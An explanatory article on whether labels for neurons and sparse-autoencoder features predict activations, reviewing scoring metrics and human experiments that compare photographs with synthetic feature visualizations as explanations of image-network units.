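# Do neuron and sparse-autoencoder feature labels predict activations? Tests with people and with models

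## What it means for a label to predict an activation

Neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, compute their outputs in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training determines the values of these numbers, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they stand for. They commonly take a small part of a network, collect the inputs that make its number large, and sum up in a few words what those inputs have in common. They can test the summary by asking someone to use it to predict the number on an input they have not seen.

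### Units, activations and labels

A unit is any part of a network that outputs a single number, called its activation, for a given input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the term for a single neuron, a channel of an image network (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture), and a feature that a second network has learned to extract from the first. Researchers say a unit fires when its activation rises above zero or some small threshold.

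Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation on every token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a feature in a very small language model that stays at zero on almost all text and fires on passages in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. The passages that activate the feature most strongly are its top examples. Its label, a short description of what activates it, is "Arabic script".

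The team picked this feature because its label is easy to check. Arabic letters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, so a computer can score every token for how likely it is to be Arabic script. Such tokens make up 0.13% of the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The second share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature also does not fire on some Arabic tokens. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different feature fired in exactly those places.

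A person who knew only the label would predict strong activations very well, but would miss some weak activations on other text and wrongly expect activity on every "al-". Most features can't be checked so easily. Bricken and colleagues give the example of text about fantasy games, for which no simple computer test exists, so someone has to read the text and judge.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

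Neurons are the obvious units to label, since the network computes with them. But many neurons are hard to describe with a short label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no visible connection. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In Bricken and colleagues' small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

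A leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five properties of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When all the properties were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Properties that share dimensions interfere with one another, but the interference rarely causes errors if the properties rarely occur together. Large networks have far more room for this. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses those extra directions represents more properties than it has neurons, and each neuron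 helps represent many of them.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron fires for more than one kind of text. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly, but the other three tokens remain equally likely the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two kinds, even though nothing in the example is in superposition.

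### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a model's state

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few active features out of many. Write *x* for the state, the list of numbers at some layer when the model processes a token. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, set out, an encoder computes the feature activations *h* and a decoder rebuilds the state from them:

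*h* = ReLU(*E x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *D h* + *c*

*E* is a grid of learned weights with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by *x* gives a number that grows as the state points further in that row's direction. The offset *b* shifts the result, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, which leaves most features inactive. *D* has one column per feature. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant *c* to get *x̂*, an approximation of the original state. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used one configuration in which *x* holds 2,304 numbers and *h* holds 16,384.

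Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the sum of the feature activations, and *λ* sets the weight of the second. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's states.

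Neither term rewards a feature for matching a human concept, and sparsity sometimes works against it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature would both fire on the word "pig", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the "pig" feature fires. The "mammal" feature then becomes a feature for mammals other than pigs. Similarly, a feature for words that start with S may fire on 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Anyone who read its top examples would label it "starts with S", which would be wrong for the other 5%, and they could not guess which words those were.

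Still, an SAE can isolate a pattern that no single neuron isolates, as the Arabic feature shows. The neuron that tracks this feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature draws on at least 27 neurons. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

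Work from 2026 has made neurons look better than this contrast suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features of transcoders, relatives of the SAE that approximate a layer's computation, closely match single neurons. In late layers, such features account for more than half of all feature activity. The extent of polysemanticity in neurons is also disputed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalizing step by step across related patterns. Neurons and SAE features both remain candidates for labeling, and the same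 test can apply to either.

### Forward simulation

A label is a kind of explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized the field for judging explanations by some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments instead. One of these still relies on impressions, because people see two explanations and choose the better. In another, called forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They also counted intrusion tests, in which a person has to spot the item that does not belong, as a form of forward simulation. Their proposal concerned whole models. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe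 their study as the first to measure how well people predict activations in the middle of a network.

Prediction is a harder standard than plausibility because a label can fit everything its author saw and still fail on the next input. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature of the language model Qwen3-4B whose published label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but which did not activate at all on new sentences containing "won't" and "don't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fits those titles, but it does not predict the feature's activations on other text. Both cases were chosen to promote the papers' own labeling methods, so they show that this failure occurs but not how often.

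A label can fit a feature's top examples and still be too broad to predict its activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found several features in a single SAE that fire on apostrophes, including one for the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll" and another for the one in "don't" and "won't". The label "apostrophes" would fit the top examples of both, but it wouldn't predict which apostrophes each feature fires on.

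Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples, however many are collected, cannot show what a feature fails to respond to. If every top example mentions a watermelon, a researcher still has to find or write other sentences about watermelons and check whether the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues reported more trouble measuring whether a feature fires on text that fits its label than measuring whether the text that activates it fits the label. They made only a basic check of their best-known feature, which fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

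### What a test has to specify

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) noted that researchers had implemented forward simulation in many different ways and called for agreement on how to do it properly. For units inside a network, the designer of a test chooses what the participant sees, what the participant must predict, and which new inputs to use as queries for those predictions.

Borowski and colleagues showed people images that activate a channel very strongly, often alongside images that activate it very weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. The team took those photographs from the two extremes of activation to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

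The label test in *SAEBench* differs on each of these choices. A language model, called the judge, takes the participant's place. It is given only the written label and 14 short stretches of text, and has to list the stretches on which the feature fires. According to Wang and colleagues, a stretch counts as active if any token in it exceeds 1% of the highest activation among the feature's top examples. Ten of the 14 are random, two are top examples held back when the label was written, and two come from a draw that favors stronger activations. The score is the share of correct answers. A score of 90% on this test measures something very different from 90% on a photograph test.

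### One label, several scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of inputs and measure matters. Out of 10,000 texts, a feature fires on 100, its label fits 400, and 80 texts are in both groups.

| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Feature silent | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label: 80 ÷ 100 = 80%. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit: 80 ÷ 400 = 20%. A label that is too broad keeps its recall and loses precision, and one that is too narrow does the reverse. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets. On their six animal pictures the label "animal" has perfect recall and 50% precision, while "dog" has perfect precision and 67% recall. Asking people whether top examples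 fit a label measures recall alone. (Bricken and colleagues, and others who work on SAEs, speak of a feature's specificity and sensitivity. They treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so their specificity corresponds to recall here and their sensitivity to precision. The 81% for Arabic script is a recall.)

Correlation combines both kinds of error in one number, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no linear relation. When the label and the feature each give only a yes or a no, one multiplies the two cells where they agree, subtracts the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

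(80 × 9,580 − 20 × 320) ÷ √(100 × 9,900 × 400 × 9,600) = 760,000 ÷ 1,949,769 ≈ 0.39

For comparison, Bricken and colleagues measured 0.74 between their feature and the computer's score for Arabic script.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is much higher, at (80 + 9,580) ÷ 10,000 = 96.6% over all 10,000 texts. That figure is nearly useless, because a label that fitted none of the texts would score 99%. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against accuracy for this reason. When a unit fires rarely, as SAE features are designed to, accuracy depends mostly on the inputs where it doesn't fire.

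A natural fix is to test on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, each drawn at random from its group. The empty label's accuracy then drops to 50%. The label in the example is right on 80% of the active texts and 9,580 ÷ 9,900 = 96.8% of the inactive ones, an average of about 88%. A participant who had to pick the active text out of a pair, and who guessed whenever the label fitted both or neither, would also score 88%. But this fix hides the label's main fault, which is that it fits 320 texts on which the feature is inactive. Only about three of those would appear in a sample of 100 inactive texts. Even correlation becomes misleading on such a balanced sample, rising from 0.39 to about 0.78.

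Now suppose someone writes a narrower label, which fits 90 texts, 60 of them active.

| | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 20% | 67% |
| Correlation, all texts | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy, equal mix | 88% | 80% |

The broad label scores higher on recall and on the equal mix, while the narrow label scores higher on precision and correlation. Either label can score very well or poorly, depending on the test.

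The same effect occurs in real units. Oikarinen and colleagues made neuron labels less accurate by adding random inputs until each label fitted twice as many inputs. When they drew test inputs uniformly from the data, the correlation between label and activation dropped for 99.9% of the neurons. When they took half of the test inputs from the strongest activations and half at random, it dropped for only 60%. Researchers often use this second method to save labor.

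The mix of texts can also change within a single benchmark. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) ran the *SAEBench* label test with two top examples, ten texts from the draw that favors stronger activations, and two random texts. For a feature so rare that it never fires on the random texts, a judge that always answered "none" would score 10 out of 14 (71%) on the original mix and 2 out of 14 (14%) on this one. A judge that always answered "all" would score 29% on the original mix and 86% on this one.

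## Real images against synthetic ones: the 2020 laboratory experiment

Researchers can explain a unit with pictures or with a written label. For an image network, they can show the photographs that activate the unit most, or a feature visualization, which is a synthetic image optimized to activate the unit even more strongly. Borowski and colleagues measured how well people predict activations from feature visualizations, and included photographs only as a simple baseline, but people predicted better from the photographs.

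### How to make a feature visualization

A computer can calculate how much a unit's activation would rise or fall if any one pixel of an image changed slightly. The full list of these rates, one for each pixel value, is the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise and repeatedly changed all the pixels in the direction that increases the activation. In its simplest form, each step of this gradient ascent is

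*x* ← *x* + *η* ∇*a*(*x*)

where *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the activation, ∇*a*(*x*) is the gradient and *η* sets the size of the step. For a channel, Borowski and colleagues maximized the average activation over all positions in the picture.

Without further constraints, this produces an image full of fine-grained noise, which activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah and colleagues therefore regularized the search, steering it toward images with more natural structure. They describe several ways to do this, each with a drawback. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels removes noise but also suppresses genuine edges. Building in a model of what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but then nobody can be sure whether a detail comes from the unit or from that model. Olah and colleagues relied mainly on small random movements.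 In each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its scale by up to 5%. This favors patterns that still activate the unit after moving a little.

A single optimized image can mislead. For one unit, it showed the eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the team generated several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and what they had in common was the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. The reward, known as a diversity term, is

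−Σ (*G*ₐ · *G*ᵦ) ÷ (‖*G*ₐ‖ ‖*G*ᵦ‖)

summed over all pairs of images *a* and *b*. *G*ₐ is a table that records, for every two channels in a layer, how strongly they respond in the same places of image *a*. The fraction is close to 1 when two images have similar tables, so maximizing the term pushes the images apart. Borowski and colleagues used it to make nine different images for each unit.

Olah and colleagues expected optimized images to have an advantage over photographs because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) explain in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that it is hard to tell from photographs whether a unit responds to a dog's eyes or its face, because the two usually appear together. An optimized image needs to contain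 only what raises the activation. Olah and colleagues also saw advantages in photographs, which are more varied and can illustrate weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones.

Borowski and colleagues were less convinced. They pointed out that regularization depends on human choices about what an image should look like, and that researchers might publish only the clearest results.

### One trial

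In each trial, the participant saw nine reference images on the right of the screen that activate a unit very strongly, and nine on the left that activate it very weakly. In the center were two query photographs, and the participant had to decide which one also activates the unit strongly. They answered by clicking 1 (not confident), 2 (somewhat confident) or 3 (very confident) beside the photograph they chose. There was no time limit, and after they answered, a green frame appeared around the correct photograph.

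Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. The participant has to pick one of two options even when unsure, so guessing is correct 50% of the time on average. Some blocks of trials used synthetic images as references, some used photographs, and some had no references. The queries were always photographs.

The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told participants without such knowledge that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program. On their project page, they simplify the question to which central image is more like those on the right.

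In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks judged 45 units from nine layers of Inception v1. The team had picked 36 of the units at random and nine because their feature visualizations looked easy to interpret. Each participant judged every unit once with synthetic references, once with photographs and once with none, and saw different queries each time.

To find the photographs, the team ranked 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, by how strongly they activate the unit. The weak query came from the bottom 20, the strong query from ranks 91 to 110, and the natural references on the right from the ranks above those. The team had meant to use the top 200 photographs, but a programming error limited the selection to the top 110. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so no single unusual picture could decide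 the result.

A few extra trials checked whether people were paying attention. In these, one query image was an exact copy of a reference image, and participants missed only 2 out of 180.

### Better, faster and more confident with photographs

Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no references. They could therefore tell little from the queries alone, and both kinds of reference helped a great deal.

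Participants were right in 92% of trials with real images and 82% with synthetic ones, so they made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic images (18% against 8%). If participants either recognize the right query or guess with a 50% chance of being right, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2, where *k* is the share of trials in which they recognize it. Under that assumption, they recognized the right query in 84% of trials with real images and 64% with synthetic ones.

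Participants also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and were very confident in those answers much more often. When the team repeated some trials at the end of the session, people mostly gave the same answers with either kind of reference image, and were less consistent without reference images. Many remembered the repeated trials, so their consistency is weak evidence that their judgments were stable.

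Photographs had the advantage across most of the network, from early layers that respond to stripes and colors to late layers that respond to objects, but not for every unit. For one unit in a late layer, four of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs and nine with synthetic images. For another unit, nine answered correctly with photographs and four with synthetic images. With ten answers per unit for each kind of reference, some reversals could arise by chance.

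Units were easy when their references showed clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs against humans or round outlines against angular ones. They were harder when the references had little visible in common, or when the deciding detail was small, such as an eye. But these patterns explain only part of the results. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

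### Elimination, and the second experiment

Some participants said they worked by elimination. If one query clearly resembled the weak references on the left, they chose the other, without needing to know what the strong references had in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well this works, using a 2023 version of the task and two other image networks. They replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. People still answered correctly in 60.0% of trials for one network and 53.6% for the other. Elimination probably accounts for some of the accuracy in the 2020 experiment too.

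Borowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23 people, in which they varied whether the weak references appeared and whether participants saw one image of each kind or nine. Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four arrangements, including the two without weak references, so elimination does not explain the advantage of photographs. The table gives the scores for the fullest and sparsest arrangements alongside those from the first experiment. The margins are two standard errors.

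| | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 92% ± 2 | 82% ± 4 |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 91% ± 3 | 72% ± 4 |
| Second experiment, one strong reference | 73% ± 4 | 64% ± 5 |

The experiment in the second row repeated the design of the first with new participants and a larger set of 80 units. The score for photographs hardly changed, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten points. Photographs were more helpful in both experiments, but the size of their advantage is less certain, because it was 10 points in the first and 19 in the second.

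Participants gained more from additional photographs than from additional synthetic images. One possible reason is that nine photographs differ in subject and background, so whatever they share stands out. The diversity term may also have made the extra synthetic images less useful. Olah and colleagues had warned that the term can add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes.

The second experiment also compared ten people who knew about image networks with 13 who did not. The groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.44), and both did better with photographs. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggested that researchers could recruit ordinary participants online. Zimmermann and colleagues later found the same advantage for photographs among crowdworkers, using a subset of the units.

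Hand-picking the units also made little difference. In the first experiment, participants did slightly better on the nine units chosen for their clear visualizations than on the 36 random ones. The difference was significant only when the team combined the results for photographs and synthetic images (*p* = 0.035). Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images even for the hand-picked units. The second experiment left these units out, but they made up only a fifth of the first, so their absence can explain little of the drop from 82% to 72%.

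### How intuitive the synthetic images seemed

Before the main trials, participants saw synthetic images for a unit together with photographs that activate it strongly. They rated how well the synthetic images seemed to explain the photographs, on a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). They rated three units, one each from an early, a middle and a late layer. All three came from a selection of especially interpretable units that Olah and colleagues had published, so the ratings should have been about as high as the method allows.

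Ratings were neutral on average but varied widely, with some people finding a set of images intuitive that others found unhelpful. Participants in the second experiment rated the same three units again after 160 main trials with feedback. The average rating rose significantly for only one unit.

In interviews afterwards, participants said some synthetic images made sense to them and others matched no concept they could name. A few called the images exhausting to look at. Four said their first "gut feeling" about an image was more reliable than longer thought, which fits the finding that people can choose correctly without being able to explain why.

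Participants used feature visualizations to choose the right photograph in 82% of trials in one experiment and 72% in the other, though someone with only the ratings might have concluded that such images explain very little. The comparison is loose because the rated units were not among those in the main trials. The three rated units are also too few to tell whether a unit with more intuitive images is easier to predict.

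### Did photographs have an unfair advantage?

The queries were photographs, so participants may have found it easier to match them with other photographs than with synthetic images. A participant can see that two photographs both show a dog on a lawn without working out what the unit responds to. Matching a photograph with a synthetic image takes more interpretation.

Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that photographs are the right queries because people mainly want explanations of how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that supporters of feature visualization had argued that its images show more precisely what a unit responds to because they don't have to look natural. If so, that precision should have helped people with photographs too, but in this task it did not help enough to make up for the loss of realism.

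This is a good defense of the experiment as a test of which images better help people predict activations on photographs, but it does not settle whether photographs help people understand the unit better. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs will choose the query with a dog in it, and will be right even if they believe the unit responds to noses. A synthetic image that shows only eyes would correct that belief without raising their score. In response to comments from reviewers and audiences about the 2020 study, the same team ran a follow-up in which people had to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph.

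Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images also activated units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. They tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs. These images could not serve as a fairer comparison because they had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable.

The network may also process images this unusual differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the final layer of Inception v1, where each unit stands for one class of object, such as cats. They made a feature visualization for each class and compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They set the similarity between two photographs of the same class to 1, and between photographs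 of different classes to 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a feature visualization can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They gave the network a small circuit that detects synthetic images and processes them differently. They could then make the feature visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Borowski and colleagues used an unmodified network, and their participants judged units in the middle of it, not in the final layer. Differences in how the network processes synthetic images and photographs are a plausible reason why the synthetic images were less helpful, but neither study tested that link directly.

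The same paper contains a mathematical argument that feature visualizations cannot guarantee correct predictions for every possible unit. For any unit, there is another that has the same most and least activating images but responds differently to the images in between. If someone knows only those two extreme images, no method of prediction can be right about both units, even if the task is only to predict whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The units in Inception v1 are evidently more regular than the full range of possible units, since participants did much better than chance.

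### What the queries left out

The synthetic images in these experiments all came from one method, developed in 2017. *VITAL* introduced one of several newer methods in 2025 and had 58 people judge synthetic images from different methods. That study compared the methods only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them works as well as photographs.

A more important limit is that the queries came from the two extremes of activation. The strong query was always among the top 110 of 50,000 photographs, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues cautioned that the results might not carry over to less extreme photographs, which later experiments used.

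A rough idea of what the unit responds to is often enough to answer such queries. For example, a person given the label "Arabic script" could choose correctly between the two extremes for Bricken and colleagues' feature and still miss most of the tokens that barely activate it.

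## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Matching whole photographs could not show whether participants knew what causes an activation or only what tends to appear with it. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to distinguish these by covering part of a photograph and asking people to predict the effect. They reasoned that anyone who knows what causes an activation should be able to tell which part, when covered, would lower it more.

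### One photograph, covered in two places

For each trial, the team made two copies of one of the 20 photographs that activate a unit most strongly. On each copy, they covered a square 40% as wide and as high as the picture with the average color of the pixels underneath. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most on one copy, and where it left the activation highest on the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

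For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, one square would probably cover the head and the other might cover some grass. Both copies show the same dog on the same lawn, so participants could no longer choose between them by their general resemblance to the reference images. They also could not use weakly activating reference images to rule out an answer, because this experiment had none.

The team tested 18 of the Inception v1 units from the 2020 experiment, two from each of nine layers, with ten different photographs per unit. They also checked that the squares did not make the photographs too unusual for the network to process normally. For 97.8% of the images, the network's top five predictions agreed before and after covering. The reference photographs rarely belonged to the same ImageNet class as the query, so participants could seldom succeed just by looking for the same kind of object.

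### Five groups of crowdworkers

Each participant was in one of five groups, which differed in the references they saw. The first group saw nine synthetic images, made with the 2017 method, and the second saw nine photographs. The third saw five photographs and four synthetic images, since researchers often look at both together. The fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the square most important to the unit. The fifth saw no references.

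Each group had 50 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They answered 18 main questions without feedback. The team set five checks in advance and replaced anyone who failed one:

- get all four questions in a practice round right, within five attempts
- get at least two of three very easy questions right, hidden among the main ones
- choose each side of the screen at least once
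- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions
- take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes in total

The rules were looser for the group without references, whose practice questions had no obvious answer.

Two of the authors also answered every question in all five versions, to estimate how well a fully engaged person could do. They scored only 1 to 6% better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness among the crowdworkers can explain little of the results. By the end, the authors had seen the same photographs several times, which if anything gave them an advantage.

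### A small gain from every kind of reference

Crowdworkers without references chose correctly in 60% of trials (±3, two standard errors). With synthetic images, they chose correctly in 68% according to the paper's abstract and 67% in its results section (±4). The other three kinds of reference gave 66% to 67%. The group without references did significantly worse than each of the other four groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few points between those four because the margins are so wide.

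The blurred photographs showed people which part of each reference mattered most, which ordinary photographs don't, so it is surprising that they made no visible difference. Participants may have already guessed the important part, or they may have known it and still been unable to judge which square hid more of it in a new picture.

Accuracy also varied a lot between units. People did well on one late unit that seems to respond to yellow and black together, and clearly worse than chance on one early unit. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some of the difficulty came from photographs in which the choice of square made little difference.

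### How far simple rules get

The score of 60% without references shows that people can often guess the answer from the photograph alone. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four rules that someone might use to do this, none of which requires any knowledge of the unit:

- **Center:** choose the copy whose square is farther from the middle of the picture.
- **Object:** choose the copy whose square hides less of the main object.
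- **Variance:** choose the copy whose square covers a plainer area, such as blue sky.
- **Saliency:** choose the copy whose square covers an area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze.

The object and variance rules were the most accurate, at 63% each. People shown synthetic images therefore scored only four or five points higher than they could have by always keeping the main object in view. Without these rules for comparison, a reader might attribute the whole difference between 50% and 68% to knowledge about the unit.

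The object rule depends on human judgment, and the three authors who applied it could not settle on a main object in about a third of the trials. The 63% score is the average of their individual scores, with random choices where they were unsure. Their majority vote would have scored 70%, more than any group of crowdworkers. But voting cancels out individual mistakes, so 63% is the fairer comparison with people who answered alone.

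Participants' choices agreed most with the saliency rule, so many people may have kept the most eye-catching part of the picture visible, whether or not they had references to consult. Their choices agreed least with the center rule, so they probably did not simply assume that the middle of the picture mattered.

### Do clearer synthetic images help?

The 2017 method works less well on newer and deeper networks, where it tends to fill the image with fine, repetitive patterns. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO to prevent this. It relies on the fact that any picture is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO builds the image as

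*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* e^(*iφ*))

where *r* is the list of magnitudes, *φ* the list of phases, and *F*⁻¹ the operation that adds the waves up into a picture. The method fixes *r* at the average for real photographs and optimizes only *φ*, so the image can't contain more fine detail than a typical photograph. This costs little in recognizability, because people recognize objects mainly from the phases. An optional mask makes the parts of the image that mattered least during the optimization transparent.

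Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 191 people with a version of the covering task. One group saw reference images made with the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the mask, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no reference images. They excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Each participant answered 57 questions about 19 units in each of three networks. All the units were in the output layer, where each unit stands for a class of object, such as peacock or broccoli.

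In a pilot with 42 people, the team put the second square where it left the activation highest, as Zimmermann and colleagues had done. The square often landed on the background, and people without references answered correctly 83% of the time. So in the main study, the team put the second square over a different object or another part of the same object.

Fel and colleagues compared the groups by the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The table converts their results into percentages for an imagined participant who would score 60% without references, the average in the 2021 experiment.

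| References | Odds compared with no references | Accuracy if 60% without references |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 1.3 times (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 2.5 times | 79% |

MACO images helped significantly more than either images from the 2017 method or no references, while the mask made no significant difference. The gain does not depend much on the assumed starting score of 60%. MACO without the mask adds 15 to 22 points for starting scores between 50% and 70%.

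Better synthetic images can therefore help people with this task, so the small gains in 2021 were not simply due to the task's limits. But this is easy to show at the output layer, where a participant who recognizes a peacock in the synthetic images can choose the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. The word "peacock" might have helped just as much, and units in the middle of a network often have no such name. Fel and colleagues also had no group that saw photographs, so their study does not show whether MACO images help as much as real ones.

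*VITAL* includes a small test in which 42 people did a covering task with nine units inside ResNet50, one of the networks in the MACO study. Participants chose correctly in 95% of trials with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those from the 2017 method. These percentages fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so MACO's lead over the older method was only two answers. *VITAL* reports no group that did the task without reference images. Since people in the MACO pilot reached 83% with no help, the high scores may be due more to the choice of photographs and squares than to the synthetic images.

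### Why the gain is smaller than with whole photographs

In the 2020 laboratory experiment, references raised accuracy from about 50% to 92% with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. The gains in the 2021 covering task were only six to eight points. People started from 60% there, which left less room for improvement, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The 2020 estimate of *k*, the share of trials in which participants recognize the answer, assumed that they otherwise guess. With *b*, the accuracy of people without references, in place of the 50% from guessing, it becomes

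*k* = (accuracy − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the whole-photograph task with 260 crowdworkers, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. That experiment had no group without references, so the table uses an assumed value of *b* = 50%, the same as in the laboratory.

| Share of trials in which references reveal the answer (*k*) | Photographs | Synthetic images |
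|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs, laboratory | 84% | 64% |
| Whole photographs, crowdworkers | 68% | 30% |
| Covered photographs, crowdworkers | 15–18% | 18–20% |

Testing people online lowered the scores, but photographs still had a large advantage over synthetic images when crowdworkers matched whole pictures. The advantage disappeared when they had to predict the effect of covering a part. This would be expected if photographs help mainly by showing the objects and backgrounds that usually accompany the cause of the activation, because the two covered copies share nearly all of these. Synthetic images were not clearly better than photographs on this task, as they should have been if they isolated the cause in a way people could use, so the result also counts against the claim that they isolate it.

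Participants could have scored low even if they knew what a unit responds to. Two copies of one photograph differ much less than photographs from opposite ends of a ranking, so a person could still misjudge which square hides more of what the unit responds to. Some units may also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things, and reference images that mostly show one of these help little with a photograph of another. For this reason, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also presents the MACO study, cautions against testing one neuron at a time and suggests repeating the experiment with directions that combine several neurons.

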